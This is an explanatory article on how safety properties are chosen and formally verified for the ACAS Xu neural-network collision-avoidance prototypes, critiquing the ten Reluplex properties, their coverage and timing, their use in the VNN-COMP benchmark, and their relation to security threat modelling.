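# Choosing safety properties for neural network collision-avoidance controllers

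## The collision-avoidance network and what a property is

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely, recommends a manoeuvre to avoid it. Since about 2016, researchers have built experimental versions in which a neural network picks the manoeuvre. A neural network is a mathematical function, so researchers can sometimes prove statements about it, for example that it recommends a right turn whenever another aircraft is close and coming from the left. A *property* is a statement of this kind, that the output meets a given condition whenever the input lies in a given region. A network's *specification* is the set of all the properties it has to meet. Computers can prove properties, but people have to choose them, and proving a badly chosen property does little to show that the network is safe.

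### ACAS X and ACAS Xu

Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection in the air. Airspace rules keep most traffic apart (eastbound flights take odd altitudes, westbound flights even ones), and air traffic controllers separate most of the rest. An onboard system handles the remaining conflicts and is most active in the final minute before a potential collision. The aircraft carrying the system is called the *ownship*, and the one it must avoid is called the *intruder*.

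Large airliners today carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, whose logic is a long list of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a survey by developers of TCAS's successor, reports that these rules set off many needless alerts in crowded airspace, and that changing any one of them could shift the collision risk in ways that were hard to predict. The successor is ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has backed since the early 2010s. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, uses gentler climbs and descents, because many such aircraft cannot change height quickly, and adds turns to compensate. The networks described below handle only the turns.

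Engineers mostly measure these systems by near mid-air collisions, or NMACs. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Probably fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision, but the definition is convenient because a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point.

### From a decision process to a table of scores

ACAS X has no list of rules. Its designers describe the collision problem as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made one after another under uncertainty, and let a computer work out the best choice in every situation. The model has four parts:

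- a set of states, each describing where the two aircraft are and how they are moving;
- a set of actions, here the *advisories* that the system can give;
- a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state after a given advisory (the intruder may accelerate at random, and the pilot may respond late);
- a reward function, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerting at all, for strengthening an advisory and for reversing it.

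Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation that turns these parts into a score Q(s, a) for advisory a in state s:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the encounter is in state s′ one step later, and γ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The sum runs over all next states s′, and the maximum over all advisories a′ available there. An advisory's score is its immediate reward plus the average value of what follows, assuming the system chooses as well as possible from then on. The computer starts with every score at zero and applies the formula repeatedly, producing a large table with one score for each pair of state and advisory.

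The designers' views about safety shape the policy through the reward function and the transition model, sometimes with surprising results. In a simplified example with three choices (climb, descend, do nothing), Katz and colleagues point out that doing nothing is best in some states just before impact. Neither climbing nor descending can prevent the collision by then, so an alert would incur a penalty with no benefit. The optimal policy therefore violates a requirement that someone might well write, that the system must always alert when a collision is imminent.

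### Why researchers trained networks on the table

The table for the turning advisories of ACAS Xu originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Its makers shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping states where the scores varied smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up a little over 2 GB. This is a lot for certified aircraft computers, which are old designs because certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

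In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a single network to imitate the table in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The network had about 600,000 parameters and needed 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the space the table takes up. Its best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of the states. Over 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely each one is, the probability of an NMAC was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. They suggest the network did better because it varies smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps from one to the next, and this sometimes makes the network alert a few seconds earlier.

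The network's drawback was that one run took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, and with up to 30 intruders around, the system might need hundreds of runs within the one second between advisories. In the 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 small networks, each on its own slice of the table, and using only one at a time. The final set ran about 3% faster than the table and had a slightly lower NMAC rate (1.451 against 1.472 in 10,000), though it reversed its advisories somewhat more often.

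### The prototype networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program for proving properties of neural networks. Verification researchers have used the 45 networks in that paper ever since. Seven quantities describe an encounter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit or values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | radians, −π to π |
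| ψ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | radians, −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of the five advisories |

Angles run counter-clockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left. The first five quantities are the network's inputs. The last two, the previous advisory and τ, select one of 45 networks (five advisories times nine values of τ). Katz and colleagues number the networks by these two quantities, so N₂,₃ is the network used when the previous advisory is the second one, weak left, and τ has its third value, 5 seconds. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and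 applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The network outputs five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (COC), meaning that no manoeuvre is needed; weak left and weak right, turns at 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, turns at 3 degrees per second. The best advisory is the one with the lowest score. The Markov decision process above maximises a reward, however, so the papers on compression write the best advisory as the one with the highest score. A property copied from one convention into the other without a change of sign requires the opposite of what its author meant.

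ACAS Xu also processes the scores further before it chooses an advisory. Because sensors are imperfect, it uses several weighted guesses about the current state and averages the scores over them. With more than one intruder, it combines several sets of scores. It also adjusts the scores afterwards with what its designers call online costs. One of these penalizes COC when the system has already been alerting and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet if they flew straight on. Julian and colleagues found in 2018 that this penalty made a sharp step in the table that a network could not copy well, so they removed it from the training data and added it back to the network's output. In such a design, a property of the raw scores describes only the network, and the aircraft may receive a different advisory from the one the network ranked first.

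All of these networks are research prototypes. The published standard for ACAS Xu, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), which the American standards body RTCA issues as DO-386, uses lookup tables. According to the scope note that GlobalSpec reproduces, the standard's algorithm volume leaves out how the designers optimised "the lookup tables" and refers readers to another document for that. As late as 2025, Katz and colleagues described neural compression of the tables as something recent research had explored, and wrote that certifying systems with machine-learned parts would take new regulatory processes. The prototypes are now used mainly to test verification software. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on checking networks again after compression, still uses the same 45 networks.

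### What a property looks like

Write N for the network, so that N(x) is the list of five scores it produces for input x. A property then has the form

for all x in X, N(x) is in Y

where X is a region of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. For the ACAS Xu networks X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs, and Y is a condition on the scores such as "the score for COC is not the lowest".

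Turning a sensible wish into a property of this form takes many decisions, and each one changes what a proof would establish. In their 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues mention, as an example of something worth verifying, that the network always alerts if an intruder is nearby. A formal version must specify whether nearby means within 2,000 feet or 10,000, whether the property covers an intruder that is close but flying away, and which speeds it allows. It must also specify whether a weak turn counts as an alert or the situation calls for a strong one, and which of the 45 networks must meet the property. The choice of networks matters because at τ = 100 the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds, so an alert may be the kind of nuisance that ACAS X was meant to avoid.

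Some properties can be stated without deciding which advisory is right. *Local robustness* requires only that the network give the same advisory for every input within a small distance δ of a chosen input. But someone still has to choose the input and δ, and Katz and colleagues found that the networks tolerate larger changes at some inputs than at others, so an acceptable δ has to be set separately for each input. A network can also be robust around an input where it gives the wrong advisory.

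### How a verification query works

To check a property, an engineer uses a program called a verifier to search for a counterexample, an input x in X for which N(x) is *not* in Y. The search has three possible outcomes.

- **SAT** (satisfiable): such an input exists, and the verifier returns it. The property fails, and the input is a *counterexample*.
- **UNSAT** (unsatisfiable): no such input exists anywhere in X. The property holds.
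- **Timeout**: the verifier ran out of time. The property may hold or it may not.

The labels confuse newcomers because SAT, which sounds like good news, means that the network failed. They describe the search for a violation.

Negating a property sometimes splits it into several searches. For "COC does not have the lowest score", the verifier needs one search, for an input where the COC score is less than or equal to all four others. For "strong right has the lowest score", it needs four searches, one for each other advisory that could score lower, and the property holds only if all four come back UNSAT.

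Timeouts are to be expected here. *Reluplex*, by Katz and colleagues, proved that deciding such questions for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program used floating-point arithmetic with checks on the accumulated error, so its UNSAT results are not fully guaranteed against rounding errors. The paper leaves that guarantee for later work.

### A network small enough to check by hand

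Suppose a toy network has a single input x, the distance to the intruder in thousands of feet, and two outputs, a score for COC and a score for TURN. As before, the lowest score wins. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 2.5)

h₂ = ReLU(2.5 − x)

The score for COC is h₁ + h₂, and the score for TURN is always 0.2. At x = 4, for example, h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0, so COC scores 1.5 and TURN wins with the lower score, 0.2.

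Property A is that TURN wins for all x from 3 to 5. The verifier must look for an x in that range where COC scores 0.2 or less. Throughout this range, x − 2.5 is positive, so h₁ = x − 2.5, and 2.5 − x is negative, so h₂ = 0. The COC score is therefore x − 2.5, which is at least 0.5. No input violates the property, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds for all of the infinitely many distances from 3,000 to 5,000 feet.

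Property B is that TURN wins for all x from 0 to 5. There are now two cases. If x is at least 2.5, the COC score is x − 2.5, as before, which is 0.2 or less whenever x is no more than 2.7. This case alone is enough to answer SAT, with x = 2.6 as a counterexample, because COC scores 0.1 there and beats TURN. The other case, x below 2.5, gives more violations, down to x = 2.3. So the toy network outputs COC between 2,300 and 2,700 feet, although it outputs TURN at both shorter and longer distances.

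Suppose somebody had tested the toy network at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The COC scores are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, all well above 0.2, so every test passes. A finer grid would catch this particular fault, but a real ACAS Xu network has five inputs. Testing a hundred values of each would take ten billion points per network and still leave gaps between them. Simulated encounters have the same weakness. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier certification effort that ran 1.5 million of them, and argue that no number of simulations can rule out a fault somewhere among the continuous inputs. Developers keep using simulation because it estimates how *often* things go wrong, which a proof of this kind does not.

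The toy network also shows why the word "verified" is meaningless unless someone names the property. An engineer who had checked only Property A could truthfully call the network verified. Both properties are meant to ensure a turn when the intruder is close, and they differ only in the range of distances specified.

Properties A and B are *open-loop* properties, which means they concern one run of the network and not how the aircraft then move. A *closed-loop* property concerns a whole encounter, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft move, and the network runs again on the new positions, second after second. Avoiding an NMAC is a closed-loop property, which is why Julian and Kochenderfer call the input-output properties in *Reluplex* "only sanity checks". A network should pass them, but passing does not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart.

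## The ten properties written for the ACAS Xu networks

To test their verifier in *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, φ1 to φ10, for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Other researchers adopted the list, and it became a standard test for verification programs. The properties' numerical bounds are much narrower than their common-sense descriptions suggest, and two of the properties apply only when it is already too late for a turn to keep the aircraft 500 feet apart.

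### How Katz and colleagues chose them

The paper includes a map of a head-on encounter, seen from above. The colour of each point shows the best advisory if the intruder were there, and the colours form regions. Katz and colleagues expected the advisory to stay the same throughout each region. But they had drawn the map from a finite sample of inputs, which could have missed a wrong advisory. They therefore wrote properties in three categories:

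- the system gives no unnecessary turning advisories;
- alerting regions are uniform and contain no inconsistent alerts;
- strong alerts do not appear at high τ, when the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for a long time.

All three categories describe an orderly mapping from inputs to advisories. A network with such a mapping may still turn the aircraft too late, and none of the categories covers how far apart the aircraft pass.

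The table below uses the same symbols and units as before. An input not listed in a row can take any value. The times are totals over the networks where the verifier finished.

| | In words | Input bounds | Required output | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower than the ownship | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC scores at most 1,500 | all 45 | held on 41, timed out on 4 (110 hours) |
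| φ2 | As φ1 | as φ1 | COC does not have the highest score | the 36 whose previous advisory was a turn | held on 1, failed on 35 (23 hours) |
| φ3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC does not have the lowest score | all but N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ | held on all 42 (8 hours) |
| φ4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC does not have the lowest score | all but N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ | held on all 42 (3 hours) |
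| φ5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | strong right has the lowest score | N₁,₁ | held (5 hours) |
| φ6 | Intruder far enough away | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; θ from 0.7 to π or from −π to −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N₁,₁ | held (50 hours) |
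| φ7 | Large vertical separation | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; any θ and ψ; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | neither strong turn has the lowest score | N₁,₉ | timed out |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds 600 to 1,200 | COC or weak left has the lowest score | N₂,₉ | failed (11 hours) |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | strong left has the lowest score | N₃,₃ | held (28 hours) |
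| φ10 | Intruder far away | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N₄,₅ | held (6 hours) |

Of the ten properties, φ6 has the verbal description that differs most from its bounds. The paper says φ6 requires the network to advise COC if the intruder is sufficiently far away, but the bounds exclude every intruder within 40 degrees of the ownship's nose and keep the intruder's heading within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the ownship's. φ6 therefore doesn't cover a distant intruder crossing from the side. φ10 has almost the same narrow range of headings and covers only intruders on the left.

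Some of the speeds are also strange. φ1 and φ2 apply only when the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more (about 780 miles per hour, faster than sound at sea level) and the intruder flies at 41 miles per hour or less. φ9 covers an ownship flying at 68 to 102 miles per hour. The paper doesn't explain these choices, the oddly exact distance of 55,947.691 feet, or the score limit of 1,500.

φ1 is also weaker than it looks, because it limits the score for COC without requiring COC to win. Its input region is the same as that of φ2. The verifier proved φ1 on 41 networks and found violations of φ2 on 35, so at least 31 networks have both results. On each of those, the score for COC provably stays at or below 1,500 throughout the region, and somewhere in the same region COC is the worst of the five advisories.

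Separately from the ten properties, Katz and colleagues ran 25 tests of local robustness, using five arbitrary inputs to one network and five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. The verifier proved that the advisory stayed the same within δ of the input in 19 tests, and found a nearby input with a different advisory in the other six. They also defined a global version, in which any two inputs within δ of each other must give similar scores. Checking it requires two copies of the network, and they managed it only for small networks.

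The paper also uses phi to number a separate list of eight simple queries, which could be confused with the ten properties. These queries have the form "this output is at least c" and served only to compare Reluplex with existing solvers, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, and the best of the other solvers, the optimisation program Gurobi, solved three.

### Two failures with different causes

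φ2 failed on 35 of its 36 networks. For an intruder more than ten miles away and far slower than the ownship, the verifier found inputs where COC had the highest score, meaning that the network ranked "no manoeuvre needed" below all four turns. On its face this is an alarming result.

Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable. They explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, which was a turn in all 36 networks. A network that has just advised a weak left may therefore keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Some bias of this kind is deliberate, because the reward function penalises reversals.

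The explanation accounts only for the repeated turn scoring better than COC. But φ2 fails only where COC scores worse than *every* turn, including turns in the opposite direction. A preference for repeating weak left does not obviously make strong right better than no manoeuvre. The five scores may lie so close together at this distance that small errors in imitating the table determine their order. Looking up the 35 counterexamples in the table would have helped to test this, but the paper does not report such a check.

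φ8 failed too, and there the authors blamed the network. The property concerns an intruder behind the ownship and to its right, with both aircraft flying fast in nearly the same direction. Vertical separation will last another 100 seconds, and the previous advisory was a weak left. The network may advise COC or continue the weak left. After 11 hours the verifier returned an input for which some other turn scored lowest. The network's advisory there was inconsistent with the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that they would retrain the network to remove it.

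The verifier returned SAT for both φ2 and φ8, which shows only that the network and the property disagree. Someone still has to find out which of them is wrong. The table and the simulations provided independent evidence for φ8, while the explanation for φ2 was an argument about how the networks behave, made after the failures were seen. Such an argument can be right, but almost any failure can be excused this way, so it needs more support than an argument that blames the network.

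φ8 also suggests how to repair φ2. It allows for the bias by accepting the previous advisory as well as COC. A version of φ2 in the same form would require that either COC or the previous advisory have the lowest score. The network could then continue a turn but not start a new one against an intruder ten miles away. Katz and colleagues left φ2 unchanged, and it remains in the benchmark in that form.

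### How much time φ3 and φ5 leave for a turn

A property that holds gets less scrutiny than one that fails, because there is no counterexample to look at, but it may be just as badly chosen. The calculations below combine the paper's bounds with simple geometry and are not in the paper itself.

φ3 requires an alert when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so the gap closes at about 1,940 feet per second or faster. Even from 1,800 feet, the aircraft pass each other after

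1,800 / 1,940 ≈ 0.93 seconds.

A strong turn is 3 degrees per second, or 0.0524 radians per second. An aircraft that flies at speed v and turns at rate ω moves sideways by roughly ½ · v · ω · t² in time t, which here gives

½ · 980 · 0.0524 · 0.93² ≈ 22 feet.

This is the best case, because it assumes that the aircraft turns at the full rate from the first instant, and at higher speeds it has less time and moves less far sideways. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass within 160 feet of each other, so another 22 feet would still leave them far short of the 500 feet needed to prevent an NMAC. The system issues advisories once a second, so it cannot issue another before the aircraft pass.

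Taking vertical separation into account does not justify φ3 either. Katz and colleagues tested the property on 42 networks. In ten of them, τ is 0 or 1 second, and if the aircraft do lose vertical separation before they have passed, no turn can prevent the NMAC. In the other 32, τ is at least 5 seconds. By then, two aircraft flying straight would have passed each other and be more than 7,500 feet apart, so they would not have an NMAC even without a turn. If τ is right and the aircraft otherwise fly straight, a turn therefore makes no difference to whether they have an NMAC anywhere in the region of φ3. An alert might still be welcome, since τ is only an estimate.

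φ3 does not specify a direction either. It rules out COC and accepts any turn, so a network that turned the ownship towards an intruder slightly to its left would pass.

φ5 does specify a direction, strong right, for an intruder on the left. But it applies at distances of 250 to 400 feet, and the network it concerns is the one for τ = 0, when the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. If that means the 100 feet in the definition of an NMAC, every input in the region is an NMAC already in progress. The turn could still matter, because most NMACs are not collisions and a little more room makes a collision less likely. On a straight course the intruder would pass 50 to 156 feet to the left. In the slowest case that φ5 covers, a strong right adds about 40 feet before the aircraft draw level; at higher speeds it adds less.

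φ4 and φ9 leave more time. In φ4 the ownship overtakes a slower intruder, and the gap closes at 200 to 500 feet per second, taking the ownship's top speed as 1,200. The ownship draws level after three to nine seconds. In three seconds a strong turn moves it about 280 feet sideways, and in nine seconds about 2,000, so in part of the region an alert could prevent an NMAC. In φ9, the intruder approaches on the right and the aircraft take between 6 and 69 seconds to draw level. The previous advisory was a weak right, towards the intruder, and the network must reverse it to a strong left. That is a demanding requirement, since the networks favour repeating themselves, and N₃,₃ provably meets it.

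φ3 and φ5 are still reasonable tests for defects in the training. A network that advised COC with an intruder 1,500 feet ahead would probably have something wrong with it, and the advisory might be wrong at 5,000 feet as well. But the two properties have almost no content as statements about preventing NMACs, which a reader would not guess from the phrase "never issues COC when the intruder is directly ahead" alone.

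### How much of the input space the properties cover

The next calculation, also not from the paper, finds what share of a network's possible inputs falls inside each property's box. It needs a full range for each input, so it uses the bounds of φ7, which are the widest on the list apart from the distance in φ6. These bounds cover distances up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), all directions and headings, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The calculation ignores the part of φ6 between 60,760 and 62,000 feet.

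For φ3, the shares are:

- distance: 300 feet out of 60,760, or 0.0049;
- direction of the intruder: 0.12 radians out of 6.28, or 0.019;
- heading of the intruder: 0.0416 radians out of 6.28, or 0.0066;
- ownship speed: 220 out of 1,100, or 0.2;
- intruder speed: 240 out of 1,200, or 0.2.

Multiplied together, they come to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one part in 40 million. The same method gives the other figures.

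| Property | Share of each tested network's input volume |
|---|---|
| φ1 and φ2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| φ3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| φ4 | 0 |
| φ5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| φ6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| φ7 | 1 |
| φ8 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| φ9 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| φ10 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

φ4 has no volume at all because it fixes ψ at exactly zero. The proof covers an intruder on precisely the same heading as the ownship and leaves open what happens if the headings differ by a thousandth of a degree. Real headings always differ by at least that much.

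N₁,₁ has five properties (φ1, φ3, φ4, φ5 and φ6), which together cover about 0.07% of its inputs. Most networks have only φ1 to φ4, which cover about 0.02%, nearly all of it in the supersonic region of φ1 and φ2. N₁,₇ and N₁,₈ have only φ1. The list also has no mirror-image properties. For example, φ5 requires N₁,₁ to advise a strong right turn when the intruder is on the left, but no property requires it to advise a strong left turn when the intruder is on the right. A trained network may not be symmetrical, so proving a property for one side does not prove it for the other.

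The volume of inputs a property covers does not measure how much risk it addresses. φ7, for example, covers every input of its network, but that network is one of those for τ = 100, the least urgent encounters. Inputs with the intruder closer than 500 feet make up only 0.8% of the range, yet every NMAC happens there, so a property that covered only those inputs could matter more than one that covered the other 99.2%.

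Volume also depends on the coordinates used for the inputs. The table measures the intruder's position by distance and direction. Using area on a map instead reduces the share for φ3 by a factor of about 18, because a ring close to the ownship has little area, and nearly doubles the share for φ1. A better measure would weight each input by how often it occurs in real traffic and how bad the consequences of a wrong advisory would be. Simulations of likely encounters partly account for how often inputs occur.

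The volumes do show how little of the input space the proofs cover. The ten properties do not constrain the network's output for inputs outside all the boxes, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give any advisory there.

### How the list became a benchmark

Verification researchers needed shared problems on which to compare their programs, and the ACAS Xu networks came with weights, properties and known answers. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tests a new verification method on these networks, describes them as "widely used". It uses UNSAT to mean that a network violates the property and SAT to mean that the property holds, which is the reverse of the convention in *Reluplex*, so a reader who compared the two papers' results by label alone would get every answer backwards.

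The main contest is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, which has run every year since 2020. The organisers give each program a network, a property and a time limit. As Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a program earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. ACAS Xu was among the benchmarks in 2025 and 2026.

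*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's set of 186 instances, compared with 171 in the original list. An instance is one property on one network with a time limit. φ1 to φ4 are each checked on all 45 networks, which makes 180 instances, and φ5 to φ10 add one each. The extra 15 are φ2 on the nine networks whose previous advisory was COC, and φ3 and φ4 on N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉. According to Ladner and colleagues, the larger set follows later work by the researchers who wrote the original list.

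The extension changes what some of the results mean. N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ cover cases where the system has not been alerting and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least 60 seconds. COC is a sensible advisory then, even with an intruder straight ahead, which is probably why Katz and colleagues left these networks out, although they give no reason. A counterexample to φ3 on N₁,₉ would therefore be poor evidence of a fault in the network.

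The totals suggest that such cases are common. In 2026 the properties held in 139 instances and failed in 47. In 2017 they held in 130 and failed in 36, with five timeouts. If the earlier results stand, the 11 additional failures must be among the five former timeouts and the 15 added instances, so at least six come from networks that the authors had at first excluded from the property in question. A count of 47 defects would include these failures, along with the φ2 failures that the authors judged acceptable.

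### What faster solving has changed

Solving times have fallen sharply since 2017, when the queries that finished took about ten days in total. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each instance so that the whole set would fit into six hours, and three programs solved all 186 instances: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck. φ6 alone took 50 hours in 2017 and now takes less than two minutes. That is at least 1,500 times faster, though part of the gain comes from better hardware, including graphics processors. The programs now also decide φ7, which timed out in 2017. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, so a perfect score on this benchmark no longer takes years of specialised work.

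One entrant, SuperSimple, solved 92 of the 186 instances with a simple method. It searches for a counterexample, then tries a rough calculation of the possible outputs, with no further refinement if that fails. Its author, Konstantin Kaulen, entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish between good verifiers. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the same competition, is built from existing problems, including ACAS Xu, by rewriting each network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The rewritten networks are useful for comparing verifiers but add no knowledge about collision avoidance.

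At this speed, a developer can retrain a network and check the entire list again the same day. She can also use much wider bounds. Wider properties would have been hard to check when φ6 took 50 hours with the intruder's heading confined to 0.3 degrees, but φ7 now finishes with no restriction on heading. Computing time is no longer a good reason to keep a property as narrow as φ3 or φ5, at least for networks of this size.

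The verification programs have improved while the networks and the properties have stayed the same. A perfect score in the competition means that a program correctly sorted 186 instances into those that hold and those that fail. Each of the 47 failures earns as many points as a proof, so the score measures the verifier rather than the safety of the networks. Passing every instance would not make a network safe either, because all ten properties are open-loop.

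Some of the fast answers are also wrong. On the ACAS Xu set in 2026, the programs ACT and nnenum incurred penalties on three instances and one instance, respectively. Another program, Agate, incurred 46 penalties after a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported. Rounding causes subtler errors. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the property's bounds by a small tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues point out that this can make a property that holds count as violated. φ4 is especially vulnerable because it fixes ψ at a single value, so any tolerance on ψ adds inputs that the property does not cover. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input bounds exactly.

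The 2026 competition also introduced two new sets of properties for ACAS Xu networks, "isomorphic" and "monotonic". Both use a new file format that can express properties relating several networks or several runs of one network, which none of the ten original properties do. In the isomorphic set, α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 instances and found counterexamples to the other four. In the monotonic set, four programs found counterexamples to all 50. Monotonic usually means that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases, but the competition report does not define the requirement or explain why a collision-avoidance network should meet it. The counterexamples could therefore mean that the networks are badly trained or that even a good network would fail.

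## Threat modelling, hazard analysis and the choice of properties

The ten Reluplex properties came from looking at a map of advisories and writing down what a sensible network would do. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes them as "intuitive" properties that must hold for safe operation. Intuition is a reasonable way to start a list of properties, but it provides no way to tell whether any are missing.

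In 2017 Lindsey Kuper, a researcher at Intel Labs whose group sponsored the Reluplex team, compared choosing safety properties for a network to *threat modelling* in computer security, while noting that she was no security specialist. She suggested that nobody can say whether a network is safe to use until someone has decided which properties would make it safe, just as nobody can say whether software is secure without knowing which attacks it has to withstand. Security engineers have written procedures for building threat models, and some of that work might carry over if the two problems are alike.

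### How security engineers build a threat model

Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003), in *Threat Modeling*, a chapter of a Microsoft guide to securing web applications, lay out six steps:

1. List the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting, such as a customer database.
2. Draw the architecture: what the application does, what parts it has and what technology they use.
3. Break the architecture down. Find the entry points, where data comes in, and the trust boundaries, where data passes from a part the designers do not trust to one they do. Code on the trusted side should treat incoming data as malicious and check it.
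4. Identify the threats. Architects, developers, testers and administrators brainstorm at a whiteboard, starting either from an attacker's goals or from a list of common threats.
5. Document each threat in a standard form.
6. Rate the threats by probability and damage, and deal with the worst first. Some will not be worth the cost of a defence.

In their example of a house, jewellery is the asset, a burglar is the attacker, an open door is the vulnerability, and closing and locking the door is the countermeasure. How good a lock the owner needs depends on the burglar she has in mind, so a threat model has to describe the adversary. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* tells designers to stop asking how a product should work and ask how someone might abuse it.

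Many practitioners now use a shorter version. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the result is good enough. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) writes that these questions organise most modern work in the field.

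Each step has a counterpart for a collision-avoidance network.

| Threat modelling | Collision-avoidance network |
|---|---|
| Assets | people on both aircraft and on the ground; the aircraft; pilots' trust in the alerts |
| Adversary | usually none, but intruders turn unexpectedly, pilots respond late and sensors make errors |
| Architecture | sensors and tracker, the 45 networks, the later adjustments to the scores, and the pilot or autopilot |
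| Entry points | transponder replies, position broadcasts, radar, cameras |
| What can go wrong | a missing, wrong or badly timed advisory |
| What to do about it | prove a property, retrain the network, add a check outside it, or restrict where the aircraft flies |
| Rating | how often an encounter occurs, and how bad a wrong advisory would be |

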